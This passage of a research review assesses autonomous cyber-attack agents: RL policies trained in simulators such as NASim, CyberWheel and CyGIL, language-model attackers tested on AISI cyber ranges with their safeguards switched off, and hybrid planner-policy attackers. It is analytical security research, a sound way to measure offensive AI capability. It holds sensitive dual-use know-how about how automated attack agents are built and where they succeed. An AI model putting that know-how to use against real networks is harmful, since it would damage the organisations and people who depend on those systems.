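ReAct was not trained on these networks. At each step it asks a language model, here OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, first to analyse the situation and then to choose an action, and it includes the last ten actions in the request. It won 250 of 263 attacks. In 12 of the 13 losses, the agent used up its allowance of invalid actions. LLM-BERT keeps the language model's analysis but leaves the choice of action to smaller models trained on ReAct's past choices. It did almost as well on the new network as on a familiar one, but won only about half its attacks on each (51.6 and 52.2 per cent).

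Ondřej and colleagues warn that these agents had unequal resources. The language model had already been trained on a vast amount of text, the conceptual agent had hand-written filters and rewards, and MAML had practice episodes. The agents were also tested on only one unseen version. The table is good evidence that renumbering can break a learned attack, but weaker evidence about which remedy is best.

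### Networks with a different size and layout

Real networks also differ in how many machines they have and how those machines are connected. *NASimEmu* (Janisch, Pevný and Lisý, 2023) extends NASim to test agents on such changes. It shuffles the host and subnet numbers at the start of every episode, so memorising addresses doesn't help.

They compared two neural networks, both trained with PPO. The first has 30 slots for hosts and separate weights for each slot. If it learns in slot 3 that a certain service is worth attacking, it has to learn this again for slot 7. The second applies the same weights to every host. It turns the features $h_i$ of host $i$ into a vector $z_i = f(h_i)$, then scores the possible actions on that host with

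$$\ell_i = g\Big(z_i,\ \operatorname{mean}_j z_j,\ \max_j z_j\Big)$$

The mean and maximum summarise all the hosts discovered so far, however many there are. This design needs 4,684 weights, compared with 77,294 for the first.

The agents trained on networks with one or two subnets behind the entry point, then attacked networks with three, which were also larger or smaller than the training networks. Both designs did about equally well on the training networks. On the new ones, the shared-weight design did better on average over six runs, both from small to medium networks and from medium to small. Its designers had in effect built in the rule that whatever holds for one host holds for all of them.

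Simon and colleagues argue that agents need to train on networks that differ in structure and in the decisions they require, and that realistic surface detail alone does not help.

### From one simulator to another

Moving an agent to another simulator is harder because the new simulator describes hosts differently and offers different actions. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained PPO agents in CyberWheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and ran them in NetSecGame and CyberBattleSim without retraining.

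The method has a hand-written part and a learned part. The hand-written part translates each simulator's observations into a common form that records, for every host, how far the attack has got, whether the host is reachable and whether it is the target. The learned part is an agent that only chooses which host to advance to the next stage of the attack, or chooses to do nothing. A translator then picks the matching action in the current simulator, such as a service scan if the agent has found the host but not yet examined it.

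Even in this common form, typical values differ between simulators, because networks differ in size and agents discover hosts at different rates. The learned part, an encoder, is a neural network that compresses the observation into a shorter list of numbers. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{adv}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda_{\text{rec}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_{\text{align}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$$

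where each $\lambda$ is a weight. The first term is low when another network cannot tell which simulator an observation came from. The second is low when a decoder can reconstruct the original observation, which prevents the encoder from making everything look alike by discarding the content. The third pulls the averages for the two simulators together. Information about the target bypasses the encoder, because aligning it would blur the agent's goal.

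The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Method | CyberWheel (training) | NetSecGame | CyberBattleSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | 0.2 | 0 |
| No alignment | 21.7 | 13.5 | – |
| Hand-written translation | 99.1 | 47.4 | 0 |
| Translation and encoder | 60.5 | 45.2 | 100 |

In NetSecGame, all of the benefit came from the hand-written translation. Saika and colleagues point out that the encoder narrowed the gap between CyberWheel and NetSecGame from 51.7 points to 15.3. The gap narrowed because the agent did much worse in CyberWheel, while its success in NetSecGame fell slightly.

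The result was the opposite in CyberBattleSim. With the translation alone, the agent chose only the "do nothing" action, because the numbers it received had different meanings than in CyberWheel. With the encoder, it captured all eight required nodes in each of 20 attacks. This success is partly due to the translator, which selects the concrete action and, in the discovery stages, the node as well. The random agent seems to have chosen directly from CyberBattleSim's own actions. A random agent that used the translator would have been a fairer baseline, and might have captured some nodes too.

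The encoder also needs observations from both simulators before the transfer, although a random agent can collect them. On a real target, someone would have to explore the network first to get this data.

The paper has much less evidence about real systems. Saika and colleagues compared how often the transferred agents used each type of action with how often an agent used it on an emulated NASim network. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.085 and 0.087 for the two transferred agents and 0.111 for the original CyberWheel agent. This doesn't show whether the attacks would work, because an agent could use scans and exploits in the right proportions and still aim them at the wrong machines. The paper reports no success rate in the emulator and leaves full emulation to future work.

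### From simulation to virtual machines

The most successful transfer was with CyGIL, the Canadian emulator that runs CALDERA's commands on virtual machines. Training there was realistic but slow. On a nine-host network, a DQN took 9 days and PPO took 12 days to learn to take over the domain controller, the server that manages all user accounts. Li, El Rami and colleagues therefore built a simulator automatically from the emulator's logs, described in *Enabling A Network AI Gym for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023).

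The method is simple counting. If $C(o,a,o')$ is the number of times in the log that action $a$ changed observation $o$ into $o'$, the simulator uses the probability

$$\hat P(o' \mid o,a) = \frac{C(o,a,o')}{\sum_{o''} C(o,a,o'')}$$

CyGIL generates its simulator from logged attempts. If a technique worked in 7 of 10 logged attempts from the same situation, it works 70 per cent of the time in the simulator, so nobody has to write down when an action should succeed. The agent sees the same observations and chooses from the same actions in the simulator as in the environment where the attempts were logged. Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulation and reality into how faithfully the environment imitates the network and how well its designers model the task. CyGIL's generated simulator avoids many of the modelling choices that cause trouble elsewhere.

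Li and colleagues logged 157,000 steps in the emulator and built a simulator from them. In the simulator, a DQN trained in about 17 minutes, PPO in 26, and C51, a DQN variant that predicts the whole distribution of returns, in under 6. When returned to the emulator, all the trained agents carried out the best known attack in more than 50 test episodes. That attack takes at least six different actions in the right order, and the agents often had to repeat an action that had failed by chance.

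Those minutes don't include the time spent collecting the log. In a later experiment, gathering data, building the simulator and training took about 15 to 38 hours in total, compared with more than 96 hours for training entirely in the emulator. The log came from the same network the agents were later tested on, and some of it was recorded while a DQN was learning to attack that network. The simulator has no data about situations that never occurred in the log, so this first result provides little evidence about how the agents would perform on other networks.

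Li, El Rami and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Autonomous Cyber Operation Agents*, then changed the network. Their original agent received a large table with a row for each host. It failed if it discovered the hosts in a different order or found more services than before, because these irrelevant details had become part of its policy. The replacement agent receives only a record of which kinds of information it has collected anywhere on the network, and whether its last action added to them. It took about 70 per cent longer to train, but still less than an hour.

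This agent completed the attack in all ten runs on each of four altered networks in the emulator. One network had new addresses, one had new host names and a new order of discovery, one had extra or missing hosts, and in the last the important hosts had moved to other subnets. All four still had the weaknesses the agent needed, and the firewall still allowed the necessary connections.

This agent decides less than most. It picks one of 16 techniques, and CALDERA fills in the details and launches the technique from every captured machine against every possible target. The agent never chooses a machine, so its policy doesn't depend on the network's layout. Li and colleagues call this a "smashing" attack and accept that the agent cannot quietly attack a single host. There was no defender to notice the extra activity.

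Standen, Lucas and colleagues (2021) had less success with a hand-built simulator in *CybORG*. They trained 21 attacking agents on a simulated network of three hosts, including the attacker's own, and every agent learned to capture the target within 10 steps. They then ran each agent 10 times on virtual machines, where 139 of the 210 attacks (66 per cent) succeeded.

The average combines occasional failures with those of four agents that never succeeded. Those four account for 40 of the 71 failures. The other 17 agents succeeded in 82 per cent of their runs, and almost half of the 21 succeeded every time. Occasional failures are normal in a penetration test, but an agent that always fails has probably learned something that is true only in the simulator. One agent never took the action that would have routed its attack around the firewall. Standen and colleagues suspect that it relied on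 a detail of the simulated observations that the emulator did not provide. All 21 agents had looked equally competent in simulation, so only testing in the emulator could reveal the four that always failed.

Other researchers cannot repeat this test. According to *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (2024), the public version of CybORG contains only the simulator, and its developers have confirmed that they stopped work on the emulator. The many studies based on the CAGE challenges therefore can't check their simulated results against the virtual machines the simulator was meant to imitate.

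Janisch and colleagues also tried one of their agents on a network of 10 virtual machines, including the attacker and the router. It reached a host with sensitive data and recovered the data in 17 steps. It found nothing valuable in one subnet and moved on to the other, where it attacked a host running a database, which had been a sign of sensitive data in training. Some connections and exploits failed for no obvious reason, and the agent retried them until they worked. It has no memory, so after a failure it sees the same observation and usually makes the same choice.

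Retrying worked because the emulated machines had exactly the weaknesses that the simulator assumed, so exploits failed only by chance. Hoffmann's objection to unlimited retries applies on a real network, where an agent without memory could indefinitely repeat an exploit that cannot work.

### General rules and learned weights

A rule such as "use a new credential on a machine that accepts it" does not depend on addresses, host numbers or network size, so it should apply wherever a program can recognise a credential and a machine that accepts it. But learned weights depend on the numbers the agent received in training, and those numbers can change even when the attack stays the same.

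CyGIL comes closest to a fair test of this idea. The agent that used a table of hosts failed on altered networks, while the one that used a general description succeeded in all 40 runs, although Li and colleagues give no success rates for the first agent. The conceptual agent's results in NetSecGame are consistent with this.

In both cases, though, people wrote only the description of the situation, and the agent learned which action to take. These experiments show that learned weights transfer better when their inputs are general. None compared a fixed set of attack rules with a trained policy on the same unseen network with the same actions available.

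General descriptions also fail sometimes. The DQNs in NetSecGame had inputs without addresses and did worse than random choice. Saika and colleagues' translation described both simulators in the same terms, but the agent captured nothing in CyberBattleSim until a learned encoder adjusted the numbers. How well a rule works on a new network also depends on how well the program that checks its conditions works there.

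### Four attack tools on 56 machines

The largest test on running machines compared four complete automated attack tools. Holm and Helgeson ran them in a cyber range with 56 machines in eight subnets, two of which could be reached only through other subnets. They ran 283 six-hour tests in November and December 2024 and restored all the machines before each one. Every tool began with access to one machine, as an administrator in some tests and as an ordinary user in others.

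| Tool | How it chooses actions | Machines discovered (of 56) | Machines compromised (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | Rules find the possible actions, trained models rank them | 56 | 53 |
| CALDERA | Rules | 15 | 4 |
| Infection Monkey | Rules | 13 | 0 |
| DeepExploit | Rules find the possible exploits, a neural network ranks them | 0 | 0 |

Across all the tests, Lore compromised an average of 97 per cent of the machines and CALDERA 7 per cent. Lore needed about three hours on average, and its starting point made almost no difference. CALDERA compromised machines only when it started with an account that had administrator rights on all the Windows workstations.

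Lore outperformed the other tools mainly because it could perform a wider range of actions. The way the tools chose actions does not explain this ranking, since the two that combined rules with machine learning came first and last. Capturing most of this network required long sequences in which the attacker exploits a server, collects and cracks passwords, and uses them to log in elsewhere. A tool that lacks a necessary step cannot make up for it by choosing better among the actions it has. CALDERA lacked several remote login methods that would have taken it further, and Infection Monkey had only 11 modules in use.

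CALDERA nominally covers 54 per cent of the techniques in MITRE's catalogue, compared with 49 per cent for Lore. However, most of CALDERA's modules come from a collection built for testing alarms, and many of these only leave traces for a detector to find. Holm and Helgeson used the recommended set of 162 actions. They point out that CALDERA's users normally add their own actions and planning methods, so the test measured the tool as supplied.

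DeepExploit's failure is the most relevant to learned attacks. It regularly gained full control of Metasploitable2, the practice machine in Chen and colleagues' experiments. In the cyber range, all of its roughly 2,000 exploits failed, even though Holm and Helgeson had already run its training mode against the same systems. They think the tool suits only machines like Metasploitable2, which an attacker can capture in a single step. Chen and colleagues describe DeepExploit as an RL agent, but Holm and Helgeson say its network learned from labelled examples (supervised learning).

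Lore's models also came from supervised learning, and nobody retrained them for this network. Its result is some evidence that a learned ranking can carry over to new machines if written rules first remove the impossible actions. Holm and Helgeson think the rules mattered far more than the learning, because the rules made the necessary actions available. That seems right, but it is a judgment about the tools, not the result of an experiment that varied one part at a time.

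They consider it daunting to collect enough attempts for RL, even with a cyber range. At six hours per attempt, the 331,000 episodes that the conceptual agent needed in NetSecGame would take about 227 years on one copy of the range. Their search for tools found one based on deep RL, AutoPentest-DRL, but they left it out because its mode for attacking real networks was only a demonstration and required the user to prepare data about the target.

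The comparison favoured Lore in other ways. Holm and Helgeson work at the agency that developed Lore, and they acknowledge that the network resembled ones it had encountered before. No antivirus software was running, and the monitoring system raised alarms but blocked nothing. The two researchers plan further tests on Hack The Box, a public platform for practising penetration tests, where other people design the networks.

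## What do these simulations show about autonomous attack capability?

A high score in an attack simulator shows that an agent can put a given set of actions into a good order. It is weak evidence that the agent could break into a real network, because the simulator carries out most of the technical work. Stronger evidence now comes mainly from attackers built on language models, which run real tools instead of choosing from a simulator's list of actions.

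### From a score to a capability

Even if an agent captures its target in 95 per cent of simulated attacks, that does not show it could attack a company. The agent might be unable to carry out its chosen actions on a real machine, or those actions might work less often than in the simulator. Its apparent skill may also come from its designers' rules.

In NASim, an agent runs an exploit by choosing a single action. A human tester has to identify the exact software, find or write a suitable exploit, adapt it to the machine and work out what went wrong if it fails. NASim replaces this work with a precondition and a random draw, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent can find a weakness or write an exploit.

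A rough model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attack has $k$ steps. At each step the agent chooses a suitable action with probability $p$, and the action then works with probability $q$. Without second chances, the attack succeeds with probability

$$P = (p\,q)^k$$

If an attack takes four steps, and at each one the agent has a 0.95 chance of choosing a suitable action ($p$) and that action has a 0.9 chance of working ($q$), the agent succeeds 53 per cent of the time. If only half of the suitable actions work on a real network ($q = 0.5$), it succeeds 5 per cent of the time, or 6 per cent if it always chooses well ($p = 1$). Training in a simulator improves $p$, but the designer sets $q$ and often guarantees a route to the target, which a well-maintained company network may not have.

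The source of a tool's skill matters less for judging how dangerous it is than for predicting how much it will improve. A tool that attacks well because of hand-written rules is still capable, as Lore showed in the cyber range. But if most of the skill comes from the rules, more training may add little.

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) argue that the abstract actions of RL agents do not transfer to production infrastructure at all. This claim is too strong for agents like CyGIL's, whose actions launched real commands on virtual machines. It fits NASim and CyberBattleSim better, since someone would have to build a working tool for every action before an agent could use it on a real network.

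### What a simulator can isolate

Simulators leave out exploit writing on purpose. If two agents have the same actions with the same chances of success, any real difference between their scores must come from their choices. A researcher can also replay one network with the same random numbers and change a single rule. Comparing expert and naive rules requires this kind of control.

A fast simulator such as NASimJax can run thousands of attempts in seconds, but tests on running machines are much more expensive to repeat. In the hardest official test so far, described below, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate were 78 per cent, that result would still happen about one time in 20. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful attack. At that price, 1,000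 attempts would cost $168,000.

This advantage is shrinking, though. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes 1,148 cyber ranges, built automatically by placing each of 287 attack routes in four versions of the surrounding network. Four language-model attackers succeeded about 10 percentage points less often in the largest versions than in the smallest. Each attacker had only one try per condition, but the comparison changes one thing at a time, much as a simulator would. Likewise, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) is based on 400 runs against the same target.

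A low simulator score is also hard to interpret. PPO solved few of NASimJax's 40-host networks even though its scans were never wrong and nobody was defending, so agents trained the same way would probably do poorly on anything harder. But the simulator shows the RL agent mostly zeros and ones, leaving out clues that other attackers could use. A language model, for example, may guess what a machine does from its name or an error message.

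### Language models with real tools

A language-model attacker works in a loop. The model reads the goal and the results so far, then writes the next command. A surrounding program, often called a scaffold, runs the command and returns the output as text. The model can combine tools or write a new program, so it is not limited to a fixed list of actions. It has also learned about software and security from its training text, and an RL agent would have to discover much of this by trial and error.

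The American research organisation RAND tested the same hacking challenges on people and on AI agents. In the first study, novices and technically skilled participants had eight hours and access to the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant advantage, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges. For *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running two of the company's 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no real security knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

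Between these studies, the models improved, and the agent became able to run commands itself instead of advising a person who had to understand and type them. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes, although the combined effect is what matters to someone worried about unskilled attackers. In at least one case, a model's result also relied partly on progress that a different model had already made on the target.

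The largest comparison of models, *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026), tested 19 models on 300 servers, ten for each of 30 publicly known weaknesses. Half of the servers ran one secure service beside the vulnerable one, and the other half ran three secure services beside it. The models received only the target's address, a general instruction and a standard set of security tools. Each attempt had limits, such as 40 minutes or 40 steps, and succeeded if the model gained command-line access to the server.

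The 19 models' success rates ranged from 12.0 to 69.3 per cent with one secure service and from 10.7 to 68.7 per cent with three. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with Claude Opus 4.5 close behind. Models that scored higher on a general benchmark also tended to be better attackers (correlations of 0.89 and 0.83), which suggests that attack skill grows with general ability. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably do much better.

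But each model had three attempts per server, and one success was enough to count the server as captured. A model that succeeded on only one of the three attempts at each server it captured would score 69.3 per cent by this measure and 23.1 per cent on single attempts. The true single-attempt rate is between those figures.

The tools also included ready-made exploits, so one model could exploit a weakness published after its training data ended. Choosing a ready-made exploit resembles a simulator, in which the agent picks from a list. But the model still had to recognise the service and set up the exploit correctly, and attempts sometimes failed because it chose the wrong settings. Luo and colleagues found that tool limitations and mistakes in using the tools held back the strongest models more than poor reasoning did. NASim reduces these difficulties with tools to a fixed probability.

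An attacker's success can depend heavily on what it knows in advance. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 exploited 87 per cent of a set of known weaknesses when it had their descriptions, but 7 per cent without them. The four attackers in *RangeFactory* also did substantially better when they knew which services to attack and which published weaknesses those services had.

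Another problem is that the three practice machines in *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) have public solutions, which may well be in the models' training data. One of them, Metasploitable2, was also the machine in Chen and colleagues' RL experiments, and the language-model agent captured it under every condition tested. A simulator that generates a new random network for each episode avoids this problem.

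A real network has no official solution for an agent to memorise. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* describes a test on a live university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS, a scaffold that divides the work among several agents, found nine real weaknesses and came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten human professionals. About 18 per cent of its reports were wrong. Existing scaffolds such as Codex and CyAgent did less well, so part of an agent's skill can come from the code around the model, as it can with RL.

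### Official tests on cyber ranges

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges that require a series of attack steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes one of them, The Last Ones, in which the attacker has to steal data from a protected company database. The attack takes 32 steps, including stealing credentials, moving between machines and working out how unfamiliar software functions. The model uses real tools on a virtual network.

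In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete this attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later results for that range and for a second one, Cooling Tower. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker began with access to them.

The newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). This removes one of the main objections to such tests. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and the security company SpecterOps helped to build it.

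| Range | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. No RL agent in NASim could build a tool, because the simulator has no action for doing so.

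AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes it harder to judge how secure the network was. If all three models faced the same error, it probably doesn't explain the gap between the newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol.

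Tests on ordinary software suggest the same conclusion. The security company Irregular gave models goals to achieve against current commercial products with no planted weaknesses. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on the easy tasks rose from 14 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

Safeguards offer less protection once a comparable model is available to download, because anyone who runs the downloaded model can remove its safeguards. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 was significantly weaker than the leading models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later tested Kimi K3's successor and Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones. The two models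 performed comparably, and neither completed the hardest range. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights followed about five months later, in November.

### What happens when someone defends the network?

Defenders can change these results a lot, as they did for RL attackers. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues first ran a language-model attacker on undefended ranges. It captured between 41 and 100 per cent of the targets, depending on the range, and took complete control of the professional training networks. They then added language-model defenders that could secure machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. The attacker's success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent.

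On two networks, one with 6 machines and one with 30, the best defence cut the number of machines the attacker captured from all to none. On a military training network, the number fell from 16 to none. A simulated company network was harder to protect, but the defender still slowed the attacker to about a third of its previous speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45 per cent.

This is good evidence that scores on undefended ranges overstate what an attacker would achieve against an active defender. It is less clear what stopped the attacks, because in one arrangement a single defender had full control of every machine from the start and could close the weaknesses the attacker needed. That is a different task from finding an intruder on a network whose software can't be changed so quickly. Several members of the team also work for the company that supplied the professional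 ranges.

*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) concludes that the leading systems were not yet reliable at complete attacks. They missed hidden ways in, performed inconsistently across repeated runs, set off decoys and left warning signs for defenders. The Zero Energy results supersede the doubts about whether a model can reliably complete a long attack. But they don't show whether a model would set off decoys or leave warning signs, because there was no security team to react.

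### A language model that plans and an RL policy that acts

Hybrid attackers try to combine a language model's knowledge with an RL agent's training in a specific environment. One reason to combine them is speed. *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) cites an earlier test of defenders in CAGE 4, in which language-model teams took about 100 times as long as RL teams to make decisions and scored about five times worse.

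Their own hybrid attacks in CAGE 4. The language model reads a summary of the network and produces an intent $z_t$, such as exploiting a particular host. The RL policy then chooses an action:

$$z_t = \pi_{\text{LLM}}(o_t, m_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a \mid o_t, z_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation and $m_t$ is an optional memory. The language model makes a new plan every 20 steps, or sooner if an action fails, while the policy acts at every step. PPO trains the policy and leaves the language model unchanged. The policy chooses from only ten actions, a mask removes impossible ones, and the plan supplies the target.

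Shaikh and colleagues tested each attacker for 200 episodes against H-MARL Expert, one of the two reference defenders in CAGE 4. An episode counted as a success if the attacker captured at least one new host.

| Attacker | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) with RL | 100% |
| Foundation-Sec (8 billion) with RL | 94% |
| QwQ (32 billion) alone, the best of 14 language models | 30% |
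| Foundation-Sec alone | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) alone | 1% |
| RL alone | 0% |

The combination worked in this environment. Qwen3, a small general-purpose model that almost always failed alone, made a perfect planner, and Foundation-Sec, which has extra training in security, did slightly worse. Shaikh and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Qwen3's more reliable output, since the program can't use a plan it can't read.

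The RL agent's zero result is much less informative. The agent spent nearly all its time searching for more hosts and never learned to attack them. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the rewards for the hybrid and did not tune them for RL alone. Potteiger and colleagues' PPO attackers, trained with rewards designed for the purpose, regularly disrupted the critical server in CAGE 2, so the zero result does not show a general limit on RL.

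The hybrid's policy earns 5 points for capturing a host and 1 point for matching the language model's intent. If the program awards that point at every step, a policy that always matches the intent would earn 500 points for this alone in a 500-step episode. Much of the training may therefore have taught the policy to follow instructions. A short hand-written script that named the next stage and a target might have worked as well as the language model, but the experiment didn't include one.

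Shaikh and colleagues conclude that neither language models nor RL is sufficient alone. This fits their results for the small models they tested in CAGE 4, but it doesn't hold for language models in general. A larger model won 95 per cent of its attacks in NetSecGame, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy without a separately trained attack policy. A hybrid may still be useful where a large model would be too slow or expensive, but nobody has tested this one on real machines.

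### Use in real attacks

Criminals and other attackers already use language-model tools. On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to many incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that the tools automate stages of an attack and let attackers reach more organisations faster. The tools do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they exploit.

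The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has described a similar pattern. At the start of November, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks and said none of the exploited weaknesses were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC warned that progress in AI had changed the risk for all organisations (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

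These notices are strong evidence that attackers use the tools, but weaker evidence that the tools act autonomously. A tool that automates scanning and exploitation may still depend on a person to choose the victim, fix errors and decide what to steal, and CISA does not say how often that happens. CISA describes tools driven by language models and gives no sign that anyone has used a policy trained in NASim or CyberBattleSim in a real intrusion.

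*The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports on documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, an early-stage US Army Cyber Command programme to build agents that can move through an adversary's computer systems on their own and "neutralize" targets. The documents went to potential contractors, so they are evidence of what the Army wants to build but don't establish that such agents work.
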